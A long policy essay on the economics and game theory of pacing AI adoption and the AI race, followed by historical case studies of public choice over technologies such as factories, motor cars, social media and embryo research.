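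These figures depend on parameters that nobody knows well, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge. When the potential damage is small, the result reverses and faster improvement justifies faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, which is the most favourable assumption for waiting. The model works only if the technology improves at a lower rate than people discount the future (4 per cent in the example), so it doesn't cover the explosive growth that some people expect from AI.

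Without regulation, firms in this model adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax on AI would slow adoption but could not change which sectors adopt it first. A social media platform may profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy, so the most dangerous sector could be among the first to adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous uses until the risk is low enough, while letting other sectors decide for themselves.

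Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, dropped the assumption that people learn nothing from using a technology. In their model, people learn both by waiting and by using it, and the firm may know more than its regulator. The firm also gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure. When the regulator is unsure what the firm knows or wants, the policy that does best in the worst case is a cap on how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Since the firm is more willing to take the risk than society is, it will go slower than the cap only for reasons that society would share.

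The cap is also the only policy of this kind that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit a technology in advance, but it assumes the regulator will keep pursuing society's interests regardless of election results.

Time may also allow people to make a technology safer, a possibility that Koh and Sanguanmoo add to their model. In the simple waiting model, if a year of work has a 20 per cent chance of repairing a harmful technology, instead of the same chance of exposing it, the loss above which waiting is worthwhile falls from 188 to about 108. The threshold is lower because society keeps the benefits of the repaired technology.

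### Slowing down for displaced workers

Slower adoption can be worthwhile even if the technology is safe. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, modeled workers who lose income when firms automate their occupation. Most can eventually move to other work, but this takes time and may require retraining, and they cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. A thousand dollars this year is therefore worth much more to them than it would be in ten years. Firms ignore this when they decide how quickly to automate. A tax that slows automation raises the workers' income in the years when they need it most, so it can be efficient even if the government does not care about inequality.

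Beraja and Zorzi fitted the model to American wages since 1980. Without a tax, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years, while under the best tax it takes 22. The tax on investment in automation starts at about 5 per cent, rises to roughly 7 over a decade and returns to about zero by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent of their consumption, other workers lose 0.19 per cent and later generations lose 0.08 per cent.

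The overall gain is only 0.20 per cent. The argument also assumes that the government cannot support displaced workers until they find new jobs. To help them as much as the tax does, the government would have to pay the average displaced worker about $19,000, or about $1.1 trillion in total. Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains when wages diverged faster than they did in the data, so the case for slowing AI may be stronger if it displaces workers more quickly than earlier automation did.

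*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) extends the argument to firms, which may themselves lose from automating too fast. In its model, laid-off workers are also customers. Suppose ten equal firms share a market, and replacing a worker saves the firm 40 but removes 100 of spending from the market. The firm bears only a tenth of the lost spending, so it gains 30, while the ten firms together lose 60. Each firm gains by automating no matter what the others do, so no voluntary agreement among them would hold. A tax of 90 per replaced worker would stop this automation, because the firm would then bear the full 100. Universal basic income would help the workers but leave each firm's incentive unchanged.

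This effect is large only if the laid-off workers were important customers of the firms that automate. That is more plausible for a whole economy than for one industry, since few software engineers spend much of their salary on software.

### When a rival can go first

The simple waiting model assumes a single decision maker who can still choose to deploy a year later. Under ordinary real-options theory, extreme uncertainty should make investors wait. Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are instead accelerating their race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Tan explains this by treating the race as a contest to move first.

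A rival can remove the advantage of waiting even if it is unlikely to act. With the earlier numbers, where q is 0.2 and the loss is 500, deploying now is worth 40 and waiting is worth 47.5. But waiting becomes worth less than deploying now if there is more than about an 8 per cent chance that a careless rival will deploy during the year, taking all the benefits but spreading any harm to everyone. Both players may reason this way and deploy without waiting, each because it fears the other will.

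### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Whether two rivals can avoid this depends on what each would do if it trusted the other. Suppose each must either pace or race. The numbers below are one rival's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 3 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. A player who thinks the rival will pace with probability x expects 4x from pacing and 3 from racing. Pacing is therefore worthwhile only for a player who is at least 75 per cent sure that the rival will pace too.

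In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets more by racing, whatever the rival does. Both therefore race and get 3, although each would get 4 if both paced. Assurance is not enough, because a player who is certain that the rival will pace can still get 5 by racing. A penalty could be enough. Deducting 2 from the payoff for racing alone would lower it from 5 to 3 and make the game a stag hunt again.

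In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue that the AI race is a stag hunt. They see two nested races. Laboratories compete with each other, and both the laboratories and American officials resist binding rules by saying that China would win if they slowed down. Landemore and Tang argue that in both races, a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader.

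If they are right, slowing AI doesn't require a world government. Each side needs a way to check that the other is slowing down, and an observer both trust. Evaluators who are hired by the laboratories and apply the laboratories' own risk thresholds would not convince a rival government. As part of the answer, Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to hear evidence and deliberate.

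Others had argued that states face a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes rivals more likely to race, whereas the standard payoff table treats the rival's choice as given.

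In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed that this would be better. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these remarks to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same thing, since it gains if the others believe it and slow down.

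Some players may also care less about the danger than Landemore and Tang suppose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Others may think that racing is better for everyone. In the game designed for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always take the unsafe option earn 68 if no disaster strikes, while two who always play safe earn 59. Safety is better for both only if the unsafe path carries more than about a 13 per cent chance of losing everything.

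Even a true stag hunt becomes harder with more players. If a laboratory has five rivals, and each will independently pace with a probability of 90 per cent, the chance that all five do so is only 59 per cent, well below the 75 per cent the laboratory needs. To reach 75 per cent, each rival would have to pace with a probability of about 94 per cent.

### What turns one game into another

Several recent models derive the type of game from the risks and rewards instead of assuming it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, while pausing carries none. If the states are equally capable, have a fairly clear idea of what building superintelligence requires, and compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, the paper's formulas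 imply that both race when a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

If the loser could still expect 30 per cent of the prize, those thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI would therefore make a pause easier to reach. When one state is far ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up. The model assumes that a pause removes all the danger, which tilts its results towards pausing. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

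*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed, and once AI gets ahead of it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the risk of disaster per unit of time is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot permanently keep pace with safety research, because either does better by racing. Between that level and (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing can last, as in a stag hunt. Above (1 − g)α, all-out racing breaks down, since a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

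With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research at half of top speed, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at 0.9 of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant risk of 0.3 would produce racing at the slower speed and allow pacing at the faster one. A government that pays for more safety research might therefore make pacing possible without a treaty, though faster research alone does not guarantee this.

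Rivals who meet repeatedly can also restrain each other by threatening to race later. If the players face the prisoner's dilemma in the table every year, one who races alone gets 5 this year and 3 in every later year, because the rival retaliates. If both keep pacing, each gets 4 every year. Pacing is better for anyone who values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If the rival takes two years to notice, the threshold rises from half to about 71 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh find the same effect of delay when firms hide their most capable models before deployment. At intermediate levels of risk, they find that pacing fails if the delay is too long. The threat also fails if a one-year lead is enough to win permanently.

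Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two firms, each of which fears that the other may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, both race until disaster comes. When it is high, two rational firms seldom race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and detecting somewhat faster that a rival has stopped can make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Very fast detection removes this problem. Landemore and Tang's remedy of verification may therefore need to be quick as well as credible.

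In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread across more firms, firms devote a larger share to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Merging firms can reduce this danger in some conditions, but it would also leave fewer people in control of the technology.

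### Who decides and whose losses count

In all of these models, the choice of whose gains and losses to count can determine the answer. In the simple model with q at 0.2, a public facing a loss of 500 should wait. A company that would receive the full benefit of 100 but bear only 50 of the loss should deploy at once, even if it agrees with the public on every fact about the technology.

The economists make this choice in different ways. Acemoglu and Lensman add up output and damage across the economy, so a gain to one household cancels an equal loss to another. Beraja and Zorzi weight people so that the government has no wish to redistribute, which lets them report a single gain of 0.20 per cent from a policy that leaves some groups worse off. A parliament or a citizens' assembly might choose other weights. It might also choose a different d, since how much to discount the welfare of people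 in 2060 is a moral question as well as an economic one.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster costs each firm only its own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted everyone else's losses. There may be a wide range of risks at which the firms would rationally race even though the public would want both to pace. Liability law or a tax could make firms count more of the losses to others, but a public authority would have to impose it.

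The models of international rivalry treat each country as one person. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation because a governing party also competes at home, and may prefer a success before the next election to a safer policy with later benefits. A president who would get the credit for winning might value racing alone at 5, while most voters, who would share the danger, value it at 3. The leaders would then face a prisoner's dilemma even though their voters faced a stag hunt. If both countries decided by the voters' payoffs, assurance that the other would pace could be enough for each to do the same. If only one did, it would be pacing while its rival still gained by racing.

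The two-player models omit countries without a frontier laboratory. These countries would suffer as much as the players from a catastrophe but might receive little of the prize.

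## Historical cases that began without public choice: British factories, motor cars and social media

Formal models of waiting assume that someone can decide to wait. British factories, American motor cars and social media all spread before anyone asked the people they would affect whether to wait. But the public had less power in some cases than in others. Most British workers had no vote, while Cincinnati held a referendum in 1923 on limiting the speed of cars, and an elected US Congress passed a central internet law in 1996.

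### British industrialisation

Before enclosure, many English villagers farmed scattered strips in large open fields, and cottagers could graze a cow or gather fuel on common land. Enclosure replaced these with separate private holdings. Landowners had long enclosed by agreement, but from about 1750 they increasingly asked Parliament for a private Act, which could override neighbours who objected. Parliament passed roughly 4,000 such Acts in the following century. It generally expected the consent of the owners of at least three-quarters of the land by value, so a few large owners could outweigh many small ones. Cottagers who used the common by custom, without a legal right, usually received nothing.

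Landowners also dominated Parliament. Fewer than 10 per cent of British men could vote before 1832, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Each Act was therefore a planned change to one parish, made without the consent of most of its residents, and nobody voted on the transformation of the countryside as a whole.

Historians disagree about how much enclosure contributed to the rise of factories. Karl Marx thought it drove labourers off the land and into industry. Allen (2009) rejects this in *Engels' pause*, partly because poor relief paid men to stay in the countryside. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer found that enclosure under Acts passed between 1750 and 1830 raised crop yields and made landholding more unequal.

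Machines transformed cotton spinning first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795. Workers rioted against the machines in 1779, but cheap yarn created so much work in handloom weaving that it soon absorbed the people the machines had displaced. The next round of machinery hurt the weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson report that handloom weavers earned about 240 old pence a week in 1806, twice as much as factory workers, but only 99 pence in 1820. Prices did not fall nearly enough to compensate. There were about 240,000 handloom weavers by then, and few had better work to go to.

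Power looms can explain only part of the early fall. Britain had about 2,400 of them in 1813, when more than 200,000 people wove by hand. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start, so the good wages of the 1790s had drawn in thousands of competitors. Power looms became a much greater threat in the 1820s, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 of them.

Workers asked Parliament for help before they broke machines. In 1808 the House of Commons rejected a minimum wage for weavers, and in 1809 Parliament repealed old laws that woollen workers had cited against new machinery. Trade unions were illegal, so workers could not lawfully bargain together either.

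The Luddites, named after an invented leader, Ned Ludd, began breaking knitting frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. Most of the frames were of a familiar type, and the knitters objected to employers who used them to make shoddy goods or who cut pay. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot". In Yorkshire, by contrast, skilled cloth finishers attacked shearing machines that could replace them. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in March 1812, over the objections of Lord Byron, and sent thousands of troops to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men for crimes connected with the unrest, including the murder of a mill owner.

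Parliament was much slower to regulate factories. It passed laws to protect some child workers in 1802 and 1819, but relied on local magistrates who seldom enforced them. The Factory Act of 1833 came 62 years after Richard Arkwright set up his water-powered spinning mill at Cromford. It was the first to provide professional inspectors, four for the whole country. It barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited those under 13 to nine hours a day and those under 18 to twelve. An Act of 1847 limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day. Mills could seldom run without them, so men's hours tended to fall too, although some employers avoided this by using relays of workers until Parliament tightened the rules in the 1850s.

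The effect of these laws is less clear. The economist Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that better machinery and rising family incomes were already reducing child labour, and that the law mainly hastened the decline. Howard Marvel had argued in 1977 that owners of large steam-powered mills had reason to welcome the 1833 Act, because it did more harm to rivals who used water power and needed to run long hours when the streams were full. If Marvel is right, reformers succeeded partly because their demands suited one group of manufacturers.

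### Engels' pause

Allen named "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. Someone who started work in 1800 could have spent a whole career seeing little of the gains. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

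Allen attributes the pause to the need for capital. New technology made factories and machines more profitable, so a growing share of income went to their owners, who saved part of it and built more. Once there was enough capital to match the new technology, wages rose with output. On this account, the inequality was part of how the economy grew, and heavy taxes on profits might have prolonged the pause by slowing investment.

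Acemoglu and Johnson instead emphasise power. They argue that employers could choose to use technology to replace workers or to give them new tasks, and that workers without votes or unions could not insist on a share of the gains. If they are right, wider political rights could have spread the gains sooner. After about 1850, workers gained new kinds of jobs, stronger unions and eventually the vote, so the timing fits both explanations.

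Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the figures. He calculates that Allen's method should have given a 39 per cent rise in output per worker, and newer data give almost the same result. His larger objection is about how to measure wages. The price of cloth was falling much faster than the cost of living, so a weaver's wage could rise when measured by the yards of cloth an employer had to sell to pay it, yet buy the weaver little more than before.

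Economists need the employer's measure to calculate labour's share of national income, but Allen lacked the price data to use it. With that measure, Crafts finds that labour's share rose from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44 per cent. The share going to profits also rose, but at the expense of landlords. Crafts concludes that wages grew slowly mostly because productivity did. The population was also growing so fast that, by the pattern of earlier centuries, real wages should have fallen by about a quarter by 1820.

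Other researchers think workers' living standards improved more than either Allen or Crafts estimates. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that real earnings rose by 35 per cent from 1780 to 1840, and Clark estimates 46.5 per cent. Clark's figure implies that there was no pause. This disagreement is about averages, which can hide severe losses for one group, and nobody seriously disputes that handloom weavers' wages collapsed.

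### Polanyi's double movement

Karl Polanyi, a Hungarian economic historian, gave the best-known account of how politics and markets interacted in this period in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He argued that governments had deliberately created free markets, while the later restrictions on them were unplanned: "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not." This reversed the common view that free markets had grown up naturally and governments had then interfered with them. Parliament had to act repeatedly to turn land and labour into things that people could freely buy and sell. It enclosed commons, removed old protections for workers and, in 1834, cut back poor relief so that people would have to take jobs at market wages. By contrast, laws on factories, public health and much else came from people who often disagreed about politics and were each responding to a particular harm.

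If Polanyi was right, industrial Britain was only partly an unplanned shock. Its markets were largely planned, though without consent, while its protections built up gradually without a plan. This picture is discouraging for anyone who hopes to choose the terms of a change beforehand, because those with power did the planning and everyone else could respond only after the damage had begun.

Historians have objected to both halves of the claim. Alan Macfarlane argued in *The Origins of English Individualism* (1978) that English people had bought land and worked for wages since the Middle Ages, so Parliament can't have created markets in land and labour from nothing. Polanyi also relied on the story that the Speenhamland system of poor relief, which topped up low wages, destroyed labourers' will to work. Mark Blaug in 1963, and later Fred Block and Margaret Somers, showed that much of this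 story came from a royal commission in the 1830s that had largely reached its conclusions before it examined the evidence.

The reaction against markets also involved more planning than Polanyi's slogan suggests. Richard Oastler and local committees of workers campaigned for a ten-hour day for 17 years before Parliament granted it. Polanyi could reply that a campaign for one law is not a plan for a regulated economy. That seems right, but it makes his contrast less striking, since supporters of free markets also worked one law at a time.

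Judged by the four tests, British industrialisation does badly on timing but better than one might expect on foresight. In 1780 cotton spinners complained to a parliamentary committee that small spinning machines were "in the Hands of the Poor" while factory machines belonged to the rich. In 1817 the writer John Barton told David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, that machinery could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo at first rejected the argument but accepted it in 1821. But the people affected made no public choice before the factory system was locked in. The laws of 1833 and 1847 bound factory owners and probably improved conditions for children and women, but they did not reopen the question of whether Britain would have a factory system.

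### The motor car in American cities

American city dwellers had more political power than British weavers, and the danger they faced was easier to see. Motor vehicles killed 36 people in the United States in 1900 and 751 in 1908, according to the Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (FHWA, 2026). Norton (2007), in *Street Rivals*, puts deaths in the 1920s at more than 210,000. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians, many of them children.

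People knew that cars were killing people, and they mourned the dead in public. History News Network's *Children Versus Cars* describes a procession of 10,000 children in New York in 1922, of whom 1,054 represented people killed in accidents the year before. Baltimore put up a 25-foot monument with the names of 130 dead children. In Detroit, church bells rang after each road death.

The argument was about who belonged in the street. Norton shows that most Americans in 1910 regarded it as a public space where people could walk, sell goods and play, as long as they did not endanger others. On this view, a motorist who drove faster than a horse was to blame for any harm, and judges and juries usually agreed. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour. The police found such limits almost impossible to enforce, and a car driven within them had little advantage over a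 horse.

Some people therefore wanted cars to have governors, devices that prevent an engine from driving a vehicle above a set speed. In one survey, 318 police chiefs favoured requiring governors and 161 opposed it. In Cincinnati, 42,000 people signed petitions for an ordinance that would have capped every car in the city at 25 miles an hour, and in November 1923 the city voted on it.

The proposal lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012. Cincinnati Magazine reports that opponents spent $7,365.50 and supporters spent $1,392.66, all of it from one manufacturer who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. The opponents had about 2,200 donors, including large corporations, and bought full-page advertisements warning that the ordinance would build "a wall around the city" and ruin its trade. The Chamber of Commerce opposed the ordinance, but so did the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor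 Council.

### Consent or manipulation

Scott Bottles, a historian of Los Angeles, wrote that "the public decided" to make room for cars. The Cincinnati vote gives this view some support, because voters there rejected a specific proposal by more than six to one. Opponents spent over five times as much as supporters, but their budget came to only about seven cents per vote cast. More than 39,000 voters would have had to switch sides to change the result, and it is hard to believe that advertising alone moved that many.

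Opponents also had some good arguments. A governor would not have stopped a driver from speeding downhill in neutral. A rule for one city would have kept out visitors whose cars had no governor, so voters might have wanted slower cars everywhere but opposed a rule that applied only in Cincinnati.

However, the petitions had three times as many signatures as the ordinance had votes in favor. Either most of the signers had never cared much or the campaign changed their minds. Children, who had the most to lose, also could not vote. And people voted only on a device, never on the wider question of what a street was for.

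The car industry and its allies, who called themselves "motordom", set out to answer that question themselves. Norton argues that the Cincinnati campaign did more than any other event to convince them that they had to. They promoted the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insulting term for a country bumpkin, to make crossing the street in the old way look foolish. Boy Scouts handed cards to jaywalkers. In a New York safety parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

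Some of this was ordinary persuasion, but some was deceptive. The manufacturers' association offered newspapers a service that collected accident reports on its own forms and sent back conclusions about who was at fault. George Graham, who ran the scheme, announced before the first forms came back that pedestrians were to blame in most cases. The *Washington Star* printed articles by the American Automobile Association under its own reporters' names. In 1924 a New York traffic magistrate noticed that it had become fashionable to blame 70 to 90 per cent of accidents on jaywalking, and suspected that the industry was behind it.

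In January 1925 Los Angeles adopted a traffic code that confined pedestrians on downtown streets to crosswalks. A commission dominated by car interests had hired the code's author, and the code became a model for other cities. Norton's evidence shows clearly what the industry tried to do, but not how much its publicity mattered. Millions of people were also buying cars at the time, and a family that owned one had its own reasons to see the street differently. Norton accepts that friendly newspaper coverage in Los Angeles may have reflected what readers already thought.

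Cincinnati's voters therefore consented to cars without speed governors and understood the decision reasonably well, but Americans did not consent in the same way to giving up the street. They changed their habits because of propaganda, physical danger and their own wish to drive, and nobody can now separate the effects of the three.

### Federal law in 1966

Congress did not set national safety standards for cars until 43 years after the Cincinnati vote. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused manufacturers of neglecting safety, and General Motors drew more attention to the case by hiring detectives to investigate him. The House passed its bill by 371 votes to 0, according to the University of Delaware Library, and President Lyndon Johnson signed the law on 9 September 1966. Transportation History's *1966* (2022) quotes Johnson's estimate that roads had killed more than 1.5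 million Americans in that century. Researchers had spent years studying how to make crashes less deadly, so Congress had proposals ready when the scandal came, much as Kingdon's theory would predict.

The law addressed a different concern from the one people had raised in the 1920s. In remarks published by the LBJ Library (1966), Johnson said its purpose was "to protect the driver" in an accident. By then Americans had built suburbs, motorways and shopping centres that people could hardly use without a car, and no national politician proposed giving the street back to children.

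American roads have become much safer per mile. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles in 1923 and 1.38 in 2023. But the rate had dropped to about 5.5 by 1966, thanks to better roads, better medical care and more experienced drivers, among other things. The federal standards account for only part of the later improvement.

People recognised early that motor cars caused deaths, but they did not foresee the slower effects on cities and the air. Cincinnati made a public choice fairly early, but it imposed no requirements on manufacturers or anyone else. The 1966 law did bind manufacturers, and it saved lives long after lock-in. This case fits poorly with Collingridge's dilemma, because people knew about the main danger while they could still have done much more about it. They lacked an organised group that could match the car industry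 over many years, as Hess's argument about power would suggest.

### The internet and social media

The internet's early rules came from elected lawmakers. In 1991 a US federal court ruled that CompuServe, an online service that did not screen users' posts, was not responsible for a defamatory item. In 1995 a New York court reached the opposite conclusion about Prodigy because it removed some offensive posts. Together, the decisions gave companies a reason not to moderate anything.

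Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote what became Section 230 of the Communications Act to remove this problem. The House approved their amendment by 420 votes to 4, and it became law in February 1996 as part of a much larger telecommunications bill. The section's main sentence bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else supplied. Another part protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Unlike a newspaper that prints a libellous letter, a website generally cannot be liable for a libellous comment that a user posts.

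Section 230 came to protect services that did not exist when it became law in 1996. About 40 million people used the internet that year, and Facebook did not exist until 2004. A company that had to defend itself in court over each of a billion posts could hardly have published them all for free. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the law protected services even when they knew that a post was harmful. Later, platforms began to choose what each user saw by predicting what would hold that person's attention. It is still uncertain whether Section 230 covers such recommendations, since the US Supreme Court declined to decide the question in 2023.

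Congress foresaw arguments about libel and pornography, which were already common on bulletin boards, but not feeds that adapt to whatever keeps a 13-year-old awake. Some people later gave warnings. In *Republic.com* (2001), three years before Facebook, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that personalised news could divide citizens into groups that never hear opposing views. His warning covered only one of the later concerns, and there was no agreed remedy.

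A second early law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, required websites to get a parent's permission before collecting personal data from children under 13. Most social media companies later adopted 13 as their minimum age to avoid this duty. Congress had chosen that age to protect children's privacy, before these services existed.

Section 230 came before lock-in and changed the outcome, so the public's representatives did make a choice. But they chose to shield companies from liability, in a small part of a bill whose critics were mainly concerned with other provisions. Section 230 limited courts and state governments, and put very few limits on the people building the technology.

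### Australia's minimum age

In November 2024, after waiting about 20 years to act, Australian legislators passed the first national law barring under-16s from holding social media accounts. The government had introduced the bill only a week earlier, on 21 November. A Senate committee accepted public submissions for about one day and received some 15,000. Polls showed strong support for the ban, so Australians had arguably consented to it, but they had little time to discuss how it would work.

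The law took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts, and face fines of up to A$49.5 million if they systematically fail. *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the first results from the government's long-term study. The share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 per cent in December to 42.1 per cent in March. The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. Most children who had accounts before the ban had kept them or opened new ones.

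Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 over the same months. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 per cent of the under-16s still used restricted platforms. Between 15 and 19 per cent of adolescents had used a fake account. Daily use stayed the same at ages 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and increased among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover. If use would have increased at every age without the ban, the ban had a larger effect than the raw figures suggest, but the sample is too small to tell.

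The online safety regulator blamed weak age checks and began investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum fine. Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, defended the law in August by comparing it to the minimum drinking age, which people also break, according to The Straits Times' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online*. He also said the law had changed the conversation among parents. But the regulator had found that parents knew less about what their children did online than before the ban.

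Three months is too short to judge a law that may mainly affect children who have never had an account. Today's 14-year-olds already have friends, habits and years of photographs on these platforms, whereas an eight-year-old might join later if fewer classmates use them. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have moved towards similar laws, so researchers should eventually be able to compare countries that enforce them differently.

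About two decades after social media began to spread, experts still disagree about its harm, though Collingridge expected wide use to settle such questions. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the decline in teenagers' mental health. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replies that most studies find small or mixed associations, and that troubled teenagers may simply use social media more.

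Judged by the four tests, the main effects were largely unforeseen, and the early public choice did little to bind the companies. Australia's law formally binds them, but in its first months it changed the number of accounts more than what children did.

### The limits of case histories

These three technologies are famous partly because they caused trouble. Refrigerators and zip fasteners also spread without a public debate, and few historians ask whether there should have been one. Anyone who studies only technologies that people came to regret will overestimate how often early deliberation would have helped. Three cases are also too few to show whether a delay of 43 or 62 years is typical. That would require measuring the delay across many technologies.

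Knowing the ending also makes past warnings look clearer than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told judged that outcome more likely from the account than those who were not. Readers who know what happened to the weavers may similarly think Ricardo should have listened to Barton in 1817. But the most recent precedent was spinning, where rioters had feared for their livelihoods and most displaced workers had found new work. A sensible observer could have concluded that Barton was raising another false alarm.

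Even the Cincinnati vote is hard to judge, because nobody knows what would have happened if it had gone the other way. The city had 103 motor deaths in 1923, the year it rejected speed governors, and 201 in 1934. The ordinance might have prevented many of these deaths, or drivers might have disabled the devices and the council might have repealed it within a year.

In the early 1970s, when traffic was killing about 3,000 people a year in the Netherlands, parents and cyclists campaigned under the slogan "Stop de Kindermoord" ("stop the child murder"), and many cities took space back from cars. This suggests that lock-in was less complete than it looked in America. But the comparison is only partial, because Dutch cities were compact, many residents still cycled, and the 1973 oil crisis made driving expensive just as the campaign was growing.

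The closest comparison to industrialising Britain may be Massachusetts, where most white men could vote by the 1840s. Its textile workers still worked 12 hours or more a day, and when thousands of them petitioned for a ten-hour limit in 1845, a legislative committee refused. The state did not pass an enforceable limit for women until the 1870s, decades after Britain. So a broad male franchise did not guarantee early protection, but most of the mill workers were women, who could not vote.

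## Historical cases in which the people affected decided early: embryo research, gene splicing, nuclear power and dock work

Massachusetts mill workers petitioned for shorter hours after the mills had been running for decades. Other groups made decisions about a technology while they could still refuse some or all of it. British politicians set limits on embryo research, and residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set conditions for gene splicing. Austrians and Swedes voted on nuclear power, and dockers on the US West Coast bargained over machines. Some of these decisions have lasted about half a century, but Sweden reversed its decision after 30 years.

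### Embryo research in Britain

In July 1978 a woman in Oldham gave birth to the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to the womb. The technique also gave scientists human embryos to study. In July 1982 the British government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. Ministers chose its 16 members, who included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. Only one, Anne McLaren, ran a laboratory that studied how mammals develop. The members took evidence from many organisations, but from fewer minority groups than they had hoped, according to Warnock's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984).

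The members asked how people ought to treat an embryo, rather than trying to settle when it becomes a person. Three wanted to ban all research on embryos. Four others would have allowed research only on embryos left over from fertility treatment. The remaining nine formed a nine-to-seven majority for letting scientists create embryos for research.

The committee proposed making it a crime to keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. It conceded that development is continuous, with no obvious stopping point. Some witnesses wanted a limit based on the capacity to feel pain, which could have allowed about 22 days. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days and the British Medical Association 14. The committee chose a point just before the appearance of the "primitive streak", a line of cells that forms at about day 15 and marks the last stage at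 which an embryo can split into identical twins. The members thought that only a precise limit would calm public anxiety. It is also much easier for an inspector to count days than to judge whether an embryo has acquired moral status.

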